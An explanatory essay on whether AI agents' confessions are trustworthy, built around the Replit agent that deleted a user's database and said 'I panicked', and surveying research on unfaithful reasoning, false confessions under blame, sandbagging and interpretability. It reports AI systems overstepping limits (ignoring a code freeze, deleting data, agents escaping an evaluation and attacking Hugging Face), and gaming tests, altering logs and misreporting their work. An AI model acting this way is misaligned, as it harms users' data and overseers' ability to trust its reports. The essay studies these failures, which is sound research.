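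Comșa and Shanahan's second example concerned temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Gemini 1.0 Pro could not read this setting directly. They asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the result whether the temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote a plain fact about the animals' size and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote of hordes stampeding across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The model wasn't always right, but when it was, a causal chain ran from the setting through the style of the sentence to the answer. They count this as a minimal case of introspection.

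By that standard, even an inference from the log could be introspective. If something like panic had made the agent's commands or reasoning text visibly erratic, and the agent had read those signs correctly, that state would have helped cause the report. But an outsider could have read the same signs, so the report would fail Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test. The distinction makes little practical difference to an incident investigator, because anyone with access to the log can check the evidence in either case.

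Comșa and Shanahan also doubt that a model's report on its earlier turns is valid introspection, because any model can take over another model's conversation history and continue as if it had been the one speaking. They therefore kept each of their tests within a single response. Their doubt applies to the Replit confession, in which the agent described something that it, or possibly a different model, had done several messages earlier.

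### Whether there is any point in asking

Benj Edwards argued in Ars Technica in August 2025 that it is a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes, and used the Replit deletion as one example. A name such as ChatGPT or Replit, he wrote, doesn't refer to a continuous person who remembers what happened and knows how it works. The model has only what it learned in training and the text the product gives it, and it may be unable to see other parts of the product. The user's worry also shapes the answer, and Edwards suggested that Lemkin's anxious question about a rollback made the model more likely to explain why recovery was impossible.

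Much of this fits the false rollback claim. But Edwards's argument is stronger for a chatbot without a record of its actions than for a coding agent with one. Gemini CLI and Claude Code each gave a correct diagnosis by reading back the record of the session. Such answers are worth having even though the same agents can't be trusted to explain their motives.

Janelle Shane's experiments show that ChatGPT can explain an action even when the conversation contains no record of it. In AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, she opened a new conversation and complained that ChatGPT had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. It apologised for putting too much weight on the candidate's "commanding physical presence". It also expressed regret for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park and claimed that robotic ducks were already leading them out.

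Absurd prompts invite a comic reply, so these examples alone might only show that ChatGPT can play along with a joke. Her complaint about radishes is harder to dismiss, because ChatGPT gave a specific, believable cause for a mistake it hadn't made. She claimed that it had told her to plant them too late, and it replied that it had given her generic advice better suited to tomatoes or beans.

Shane concludes that chatbots' apologies and "self-reflection" are meaningless. Her examples support only the narrower claim that a model can write a convincing apology for something that never happened, so a convincing apology is not evidence that the explanation in it is true. The Replit agent at least had a log and a real deletion to work from.

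A developer writing for O'Reilly described Claude agents that kept proposing to leave bug fixes for a later release, although a standing instruction ruled this out and the agents could quote it. The developer asked one agent to examine its own conduct and label each claim as either visible in the transcript or a guess about why it had acted. The developer trusted only the claims visible in the transcript. One finding was that the agent's outputs followed whatever the user had signalled in their last message, which anyone can check by reading the conversation.

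The labels didn't solve everything. When the developer suggested that the agent was neglecting the middle of long conversations, the agent answered that it found no evidence of this. But a transcript doesn't show which parts of a text influenced a model most, so finding no evidence means little. In an earlier review, the agent had also written that it "felt pressure" to hand over scripts that were ready to run, while noting that there was no real deadline. Like the Replit agent's panic, this pressure supposedly caused an action, but no log entry can confirm that it existed.

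The developer also gave the transcript to the model in a fresh conversation, where it had no earlier answers to stay consistent with. This is a sensible way to get a second opinion, but that opinion may not be independent. According to an AI-assisted essay by Venkatesh Rao, METR used AI agents to analyse a large set of transcripts in 2026 and found that they often adopted the perspective of the agent they were studying.

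### What a confession can do to later work

An agent's confession stays in its context window and may affect what it does next. In *Do not yell at the language model*, written within days of the Replit deletion, Sean Goedecke called forcing a model to admit mistakes "a really bad idea". He argues that a model produces text in keeping with a persona, which the conversation can shift. A model that has called the user "bro" is more likely to do so again, and a model that has written a page of grovelling is more likely to act like an incompetent speaker and make more mistakes. He recommends a brief, matter-of-fact correction or, better still, going back to the point before the error and rewording the request.

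Goedecke offers no measurements, and we can't get them from Lemkin's project. The agent called itself lazy and deceptive on 16 July, and the database was empty two days later, which is the order Goedecke would predict. But the agent had already overwritten data on 13 July, before any confession on record. Its violation of the new freeze on 20 July fits the prediction less well, because Lemkin had rolled the project back by then. If the rollback also reset the agent's memory, as Replit's feature was supposed to, the worst confessions may no longer have been in the context window.

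Other users' experience is just as ambiguous. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that a chatbot's quick admission of error is often followed by another error. In the O'Reilly case, an agent admitted inventing a future release to hold unfinished work, then postponed 11 of 15 fixes within a day. The confession clearly hadn't fixed the problem, but it probably hadn't caused it either, since a second agent with separate memory made the same kind of proposal. To test Goedecke's claim, someone would have to copy a session after a mistake, prompt an abject apology in one copy and make a plain correction in the other, then count the errors that followed in each.

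His advice rests on a well-founded idea, that a model's earlier words influence its later actions. Rao develops it using the events of July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a security evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Many of the agents believed that a scoring program would inspect their transcripts and reject correct answers obtained in the wrong way. They described themselves as "poisoned" and organised work on altering logs. No such check existed, but the text expressing this belief passed from agent to agent and changed what they did.

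Rao concludes that a model's narration can steer its behaviour and still be wrong as an explanation. He proposes testing for this influence by changing the narration, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and checking whether the agent's later actions change. A change would show that the narration influenced those actions, but not that it accurately described the computation that produced it.

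The Replit agent wrote "I panicked" after the deletion, so those words could influence the rest of the session but not the command that came before them. If the agent had generated alarmed text before the command, for instance that the database was empty and it had to fix this immediately, that text could have made a rash command more likely, even without anything resembling panic inside the model. An investigator with access to the same model could test this by deleting the alarmed text, rerunning the session from that point many times, and counting how often the agent still issued the command.

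## Experiments comparing models' explanations with their behaviour

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested models' explanations by changing one thing in the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions that thing. If the answer changes and the explanation gives only other reasons, the explanation has left out part of the cause. An investigator who edits an agent's context, reruns the session and counts what changes is using the same method, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

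Most of the early experiments used exam questions. Several from 2026 use coding agents, and in some of those the agent is blamed for a fault it didn't cause, which makes them more like what happened between Lemkin and the Replit agent.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Later experiments followed the design Miles Turpin and colleagues used in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). On new questions, the models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning to support it. Of the 426 explanations of such answers that the team read, one mentioned the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the result as models rationalising answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.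 The result resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, in which position affected people's choices but nobody gave it as a reason.

Reasoning models, which write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, looked more promising because that reasoning often affects the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. In those cases, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so more detail did not indicate that an explanation was accurate.

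The team also trained a model in settings where following a cue to a wrong answer earned the full reward. The model learned to follow the cue on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time.

Unlike Lemkin, who questioned his agent, Chen's team did not ask the models why they had changed their answers. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning might still admit to using it if asked. The planted hints are also artificial, but omissions also occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes contradicted themselves by giving the same answer to both, and supported it with a different line of reasoning each time. Reasoning models also did this, but less often.

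Later work mostly confirms that improvement, but the problem remains. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, although the study tested only hints about what the user believed. It also cites evidence that faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model, so a score on exam questions may be a poor guide to faithfulness in a coding session. Developers publish few figures that would help. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both report some, but they measure faithfulness and present the results differently.

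In all these experiments, the model never stated the cause of its behaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined agents that did, in 467 episodes where an agent got a test to pass by violating the specification it was supposed to follow. In 454 of them, two judges agreed that the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict. In 161, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. But the judges found that only 259 final reports disclosed the conflict even partly, including reports that mentioned the odd behaviour without saying that it broke the specification. The disclosure rate varied widely between models.

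An agent's last message can omit something it wrote a few steps earlier, which is another reason to obtain any reasoning text the Replit agent generated before the push.

Agents' work reports have similar faults outside experiments. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and compared each with the record of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). They also studied a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. Most of these overstated success, for example by calling a task done when part of it was missing. In 25, the agent had presented one cause as established when the evidence didn't rule out others.

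One of these 25 concerned an app that played no sound. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The main agent's report then stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data". A replacement got around the fault, but it also bypassed several other components, so it didn't show which one was faulty. The Replit agent may likewise have presented a guess as fact when it said "I panicked", but nobody has found even a tentative version of that claim from before the loss.

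### Admissions of things that did not happen

The omissions make a model's account look better or tidier than the facts. Lemkin's agent seemed to make the damage sound worse than it was when it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Other models do this too, and researchers have studied how the user's wording causes it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration that models can admit to mistakes they didn't make. After a model answered a factual question, the researchers said they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether it was sure, without offering any new evidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

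Longer reasoning did not stop models from abandoning correct answers when told they were wrong. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) tested three reasoning models by telling them that their answers to questions about images and charts were wrong. On one set of mathematical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by 35.4 percentage points from 77.6% after the false correction.

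The strength of the wording also matters. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, asked models about short videos and then challenged their answers in three ways. Qwen3-VL dropped 17% of its correct answers when the challenge was only "Are you sure?" It dropped 26% when the challenge was an exclamation about such a basic mistake, and 41% when the exclamation ended with a flat statement that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro dropped between 6% and 9% under all three wordings. The paper gives the same figures under two different system prompts, so it isn't clear which instructions the models had, but the order of the three wordings is the same either way.

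The effect of scolding depended on the form of the answer. On multiple-choice questions, the exclamation alone made Qwen3-VL abandon 5% of its correct answers, and adding the flat denial raised this to 34%. On questions it answered in its own words, the exclamation alone made it abandon 42%, and adding the denial raised this by about three points. Lemkin's agent was also writing freely, with no fixed options to keep it to an earlier answer.

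Tang and colleagues also found that models invented reasons for mistakes they hadn't made. In one case, Qwen3-VL correctly said that a girl in a video had long hair. When the user denied it, the model withdrew its answer and blamed "low lighting and motion blur". It produced this plausible technical explanation because the user had said it was wrong.

A model can make a false admission even when the user isn't angry. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to hide anything. It falsely confessed to four things, including having a "hidden" objective, but answered no when asked if it had a "secret" one.

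They put the same questions to a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. This version did have a concealed goal. It too admitted to a "hidden" objective and denied having a "secret" one, but then said yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world, which it did not have. Someone who asked only one of these questions would have got a clear answer and no sign that rewording the question could change it. On a related set of questions, two newer Qwen models falsely confessed to traits at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% to 20% for Llama.

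*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like Lemkin's exchange. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks that test how agents react to false blame. In each task, the agent's work is correct when the accusation arrives. The project files contain the reasons for the work, but the fact that would refute the accusation is somewhere the agent can't look, such as another company's system, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Afterwards, a program runs a fixed series of events, such as connections to a website, to find anything the agent broke.

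The table gives results for six of the 14 models, all running in the coding tool Claude Code. "Accepted blame" includes partial acceptance.

| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

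Another model labelled each transcript by whether the agent had accepted blame. Its labels matched those of human experts in 85% of the runs the experts checked, so small differences between models mean little, but the range across models is far too wide for labelling errors to explain.

These rates limit how much a confession can prove. By Bayes' rule, a confession multiplies the odds that an agent was at fault by its confession rate when at fault divided by its confession rate when not at fault. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that multiplier is at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4, which assumes it always confesses to real faults. For Claude Sonnet 5, the maximum is about 28. Mao and colleagues designed their accusations to be misleading, so everyday rates of false confession may be lower. They also didn't test the Claude 4 models that Lemkin reportedly used, and Sonnet 5's rate differed too much from the other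 models' to safely guess what the Claude 4 rates would be.

The source of the accusation affected the outcome. When it was in a project file that the agent read as standing context, the agent accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. The most damaging kind of pressure was a claim from someone in authority. Another kind was a project file that described the agent as prone to the mistake in question. Lemkin's session may have contained something similar in the agent's own confession of 16 July. The software around the model also affected the results. Grok 4.5 accepted blame in 43% of runs in another coding tool, OpenCode.

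Strong models often took a damaging action after citing the evidence against it, sometimes within a few steps. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a correctly installed security certificate for a connection fault. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable the site's secure connections, and then removed it.

Mao and colleagues gave agents a simple written rule to produce new, checkable evidence from the project before undoing any verified work. Across two models and four coding tools, the rule cut the severity of false confessions by about 57%. Lemkin could have added such a rule to replit.md. Given how the agent treated the rest of that file, it might not have obeyed, but the rule would at least have worked against the pressure of his accusations.

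Models also differ widely in other tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes one in which a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user without pointing out the contradiction in all six of their replies, while Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did so in six replies each. Six replies per model is a small sample, but such a clean split is unlikely to be chance.

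How readily a model criticises itself seems to be partly a matter of style. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to their authors' ages, then gave them the correct matches and asked why they had chosen as they did. Of DeepSeek V4's 114 explanations, 108 opened by thanking the user and 68 contained some form of the word "stereotype". It was also the least accurate model when it saw the answers without background, at 23%, and the most confident.

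Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its own errors doesn't indicate how good its judgment is. A model that makes more errors has more to criticise, which weakens the comparison with accurate models. But GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, and mentioned stereotypes in only two of its 114 explanations, so two models with similar accuracy wrote very different confessions. The study covers only three texts and relies on word counts rather than an assessment of meaning, so it is more a useful illustration than a measurement.

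Models can also be too slow to find fault with their own work. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an agent named and rejected a wrong claim from its own reasoning more often when researchers presented the claim, word for word, as someone else's. Telling the agent to distrust itself, while leaving the claim where it was, didn't have this effect. So the same model may overlook a real error in its own work until a user objects, and then admit to an imaginary one. This gives investigators a reason to present the log as another agent's work and ask what went wrong.

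### Evidence that self-reports can be accurate

None of this rules out accurate self-knowledge. Researchers look for it by comparing what a model says about itself with what an outsider could have worked out.

*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character they would write. They then trained a second model on the first model's actual behaviour and compared the two sets of predictions. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more fine-tuning, its predictions about itself also changed. The advantage in self-prediction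 disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting something about a long story the model would write.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, tested whether models can report how much different factors influence their choices. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated weights, so that one attribute might count heavily in an option's favour and another slightly against it. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that corresponded to the instilled weights. Training the models to give such reports made the reports more accurate, including those about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled.

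This is good evidence that a model's account of its decisions can be more than a guess about what people usually care about. The weights were random, so a model that only wrote what sounded plausible would get them wrong. But a model could still work out its preferences by imagining a few choices and generalising from them, without access to the process that made a particular decision.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Siyuan Song and colleagues, presents contrary evidence. They tested 21 open models on a kind of knowledge that researchers can measure directly, the probability a model assigns to a sentence. They asked each model whether sentences were grammatical or which word should come next, and compared its answers with its own probabilities and with those of the other models. If a model could consult its own knowledge, its answers should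 match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's, but the researchers found no such advantage.

Binder's and Plunkett's models were fine-tuned either to predict their own behaviour or to have a strong new preference they could report, while Song's models had no such fine-tuning. Song's comparison is also stricter because it guards against the training differences that could explain GPT-4o's poorer predictions of Llama. The most likely interpretation is that models can learn to report some facts about themselves but don't necessarily do so by default.

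*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests the usefulness of explanations in another way. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient is likely to have heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a related question, both with and without seeing the explanation. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. The paper also reports that models benefit from knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks, though differences in training would need to be ruled out here too.

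In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants also predicted a model's answers more accurately, and felt more confident, after reading its explanations. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

An investigator could hold "I panicked" to the same standard. If the statement is informative, it should help someone predict what the agent does in similar sessions. One prediction might be that the agent runs risky commands after queries come back empty but not after they return rows. A tester could run both versions many times and count how often the agent runs such commands. If it ran them just as often when queries returned rows, then neither the empty results nor any reaction to them would explain the behaviour. If it ran them more often after empty results, that would support the part of the confession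 about the trigger, but it would not distinguish panic from a routine habit of resetting databases that look broken.

### OpenAI's trained confessions

In December 2025 OpenAI published *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which describes a way of training models to admit faults more reliably. The model first answers the user as usual. A separate message then requests a confession, in which the model lists the instructions and other standards its answer should have met, says whether it met each one, and notes any doubts or conflicts. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting to cheating does not reduce that reward.

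*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confession training to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained. The judge can make mistakes, so the method depends on honesty being the easier way to satisfy the judge. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, training will favour fooling the tests. If a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest one still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely, because showing how one cheated is much easier than solving the original problem.

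An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supported this. The model had to write text with an exact number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training and ended close to 100%.

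OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5 Thinking and tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well.

In January 2026 Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state explicitly that it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour. When it hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference, because even the untrained model mostly said so correctly or didn't mention misbehaviour. A neutral request for a confession therefore produced few false ones, unlike the accusations in CAVE-Bench.

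The method is more likely to miss a fault that came from real confusion than one the model committed on purpose, since the model can't report an error it hasn't recognised. The fixed format also directs the model to the standards it thinks of listing, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not reveal problems nobody knew to ask about. A monitoring program was often worse at detecting what had influenced an answer when they gave it confessions instead of the model's reasoning text.

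The failure most relevant to Lemkin's case came in a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model had been told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Its confessions on this test seemed to get worse after training aimed at honesty. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

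An angry user's questions create conditions almost opposite to OpenAI's. OpenAI makes the same request whether or not anything went wrong, and the model can answer that it complied. Lemkin asked a leading question about the code freeze that named the offence. OpenAI's judge is supposed to penalise false confessions, while Lemkin had no immediate way to tell a false confession from a true one. A model that has learned to please users may also express more regret when the user is upset, as Qwen3-VL did when people scolded it.

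The two kinds of confession can still overlap. If someone had sent the Replit agent OpenAI's request, an honest response would have listed the instruction to make no changes without permission and marked it as broken. The agent told Lemkin that it had broken this instruction, and that admission is among the best-supported things it wrote. "Panicked" would have been less relevant in OpenAI's format, because there the agent has to say whether it met each standard and why the judge should believe it.

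Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much a model's access to its earlier computations improves its confessions. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. This comparison would be especially useful for a product like Replit's, which uses more than one model.

### An agent asked about an earlier command

The results on false admissions apply most directly to Lemkin's agent. Like the agents in CAVE-Bench, it lacked the information it needed to answer correctly when Lemkin asked about recovery. However, agents in CAVE-Bench were blamed only for correct work, whereas Lemkin's data really was missing. The benchmark therefore gives more reason to doubt the details of the confession than to doubt that the agent caused the loss.

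Good written records seem to matter more to an agent's reliability than how recent the work is, so a delay doesn't necessarily make an agent less reliable. In half of the CAVE-Bench task types, the agent inherited finished work along with saved evidence, as it might after a break or a handover. In the others, it had just done and checked the work itself. Agents ignored the evidence slightly more often when they had just done the work, and the ten models with the best overall scores also accepted blame more readily in those tasks.

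A long session may leave poor records, though, if the platform replaces older text with a summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' summaries with their logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. A summary mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone who read only the summary could recover about a fifth of the log. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. An agent that relied on such a summary hours later could easily miss the command that emptied a table.

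An outside check can work well when it has the full log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives a model the log and a list of common faults. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked to find them. Such a detector could have flagged the mismatch between "No changes detected" and a push that destroyed data, but it would have had nothing to compare "I panicked" with. It also needs an accurate log, which investigators can't always assume they have. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts.

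The hint experiments apply less well to the Replit case because they concern reasoning that a model generates just before a single answer. They show that even this reasoning can omit a cause of the answer, so one might infer that an explanation written many commands later would be no more complete. However, an agent can also reread its log, and may be able to find an external cause there once someone asks.

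Binder's and Plunkett's results support the confession least. Their models reported stable habits and preferences, which influence many decisions and can be learned through training. Panic would be a passing state that affected one command. By analogy, a suitably trained agent might correctly report that it tends to run a push whenever the tables look wrong. Lemkin's agent had no known training of this kind, and it claimed to remember a single moment.

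None of these studies involved giving a coding agent a known reason to run a destructive command and then asking it why, after different delays and in different tones. A researcher could plant a misleading error message in a test project, confirm through repeated runs that the message makes the command more likely, and then question copies of the same session, some neutrally and others with an accusation. If the agents cited the error message when asked neutrally and their own panic when accused, the experiment would show how much the user's tone influences such a confession.

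## Evidence from inside models on introspection and emotion

A state resembling panic could have helped produce the agent's push command without showing up in the text, and experiments that compare a model's words with its behaviour would miss it. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can record and change its internal activity, then see what the model does or writes about itself. Much of this work comes from Anthropic, which made the models behind Replit's agent. Outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of those models, but they have repeated some of the experiments on models that anyone can download.

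### Reading and changing activations

For each token, a model's layers compute numbers called activations. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, but some combinations do. To find the combination for a concept, researchers can run the model on text that involves the concept and on similar text that doesn't, then subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is a vector that represents the concept.

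Researchers can tell when the concept is active by measuring how strongly this vector is present at each token. They can also add the vector to the activations while the model runs, a technique called steering, which makes the concept more active than the text alone would. Steering is the better test of cause. If strengthening the concept without changing the text makes an action more common, the concept can contribute to that action.

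Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a more detailed method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which each respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced which features activated which others on a given prompt, and checked traces by suppressing some of those features in the real model.

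One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the word wasn't in the prompt. When researchers suppressed those features, the model chose decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. So a concept can determine what a model writes next without appearing in the transcript, and someone reading the transcript can only guess at it.

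With this method, Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of the model's behavior for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The same team looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Given 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. In the first, which was approximate, features for adding something near 57 led to features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, which dealt only with the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

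The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before, and none of the features they describe carries a 1.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. Training adjusts a model's internal workings until it gets sums right, but doesn't give the model information about those workings. The model learns separately how to explain sums, by imitating explanations that people wrote.

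The model's explanation describes a valid method, reaches the right answer, and is partly accurate, since the model did use the last digits, 6 and 9. It is wrong only about how the model arrived at 95 in this case. Anyone who knew the question and the answer could have written the same explanation, so by the standard Nisbett and Wilson applied to people, it is not evidence that the model had access to its own computation.

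"How did you get that?" may be a request for a method, and a person who simply knew the answer might also describe carrying the 1. The model may therefore have been following a convention, not failing at introspection. That wouldn't make the agent's confession much more credible, because "Why did you do that?" has its own convention of giving a motive, and "I panicked" satisfies it.

A model's stated reason can also match its internal activity. In the pregnancy example, the model then wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, and the team's intervention had shown that pre-eclampsia features influenced the choice. But a doctor reading the same prompt would have given the same reason, so the model could have reached the right explanation by inference. Together, the two examples suggest that a model's explanation is most likely to be right when the model did something in the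 usual way. Nobody knows whether that holds for a coding agent that runs a push after its queries come back empty.

The paper may also help explain why the agent gave a motive instead of writing that it didn't know. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar topics suppress them. The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin and declined to answer when asked which sport he plays. After the researchers activated the features for familiar topics, it named a sport seemingly at random. Reasons for rash behaviour are a very familiar topic in human writing, so a question about motive might suppress the default in a similar way, but this is speculation.

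### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested introspection by putting a known state into a model and asking the model about it. Lindsey first told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations. On some trials, Lindsey then added the vector for a randomly chosen word and asked whether the model detected anything. Lindsey could check the model's report against the word that had been added.

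To count as a success, a response had to be coherent, say that there was an injected thought, identify it, and report detecting it before mentioning the word. Without this last condition, a model could pass by writing "ocean" under the influence of the vector and then inferring the injection from the out-of-place word in its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In 100 control trials with nothing planted, none of the standard Claude models falsely reported a thought. Planting the same vectors before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often, so the vectors weren't simply biasing it toward yes.

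In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The planted concept had affected its words but not its report, much as the hints in earlier experiments changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In another, the model first denied the thought, then changed its answer after writing "amphitheaters".

The wording of the question made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes on 20% of trials with nothing planted and 42% of trials with a concept planted. Only two of the 50 planted trials suggested that it had recognised the concept. This question is closer to what an ordinary user might ask. Given the 20% rate, the lack of false alarms in the main experiment doesn't mean that Claude's reports about itself are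 generally free of them.

Even in the successful trials, Lindsey counts only the detection and the name of the concept as confirmed. The models often added more, for example that a thought felt intense or artificial, and some described emotional reactions. The experiment could not check these additions. The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" is the same kind of claim, since it describes the character of a state that nobody had planted or measured.

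The nine models Lindsey tested included Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two that Lemkin's project reportedly used. Opus 4, which may have written the confession, was one of the two best performers. It had some measurable ability to report on its own activations, though it failed far more often than it succeeded.

### Words put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model about something it had already written, which is closer to Lemkin's situation. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

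Lindsey then repeated the test with the vector for "bread" planted in the activations for the original sentence. The text was the same, but the model was now more likely to accept the word as its own. Planting a concept that didn't match the word, or planting the matching concept only at the later question, had no similar effect. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

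Only the activations differed, so the model can't have been judging from the text alone. It was using something like a trace of what it had been about to say. This is the best available evidence that an agent asked about an earlier command could draw on its internal state from before that command. If something like panic had been present then, the agent's confession could have reflected some information about it.

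But when the model accepted a planted word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example, it began a rationalisation but abandoned it, apparently because it was too strange. These invented reasons resemble the explanations people gave for choosing faces they hadn't chosen. The model's answer about whether it had meant the word depended on its earlier state, but its explanation of why it had thought of the word didn't have to depend on that state.

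The Replit agent's confession answered both kinds of question. The agent accepted the push as its own act, and nothing suggests that anyone else had inserted the command, so its claim to have run it may have rested on more than the log. It gave panic as the reason it ran the command, and models in this experiment invented their answers to that kind of question.

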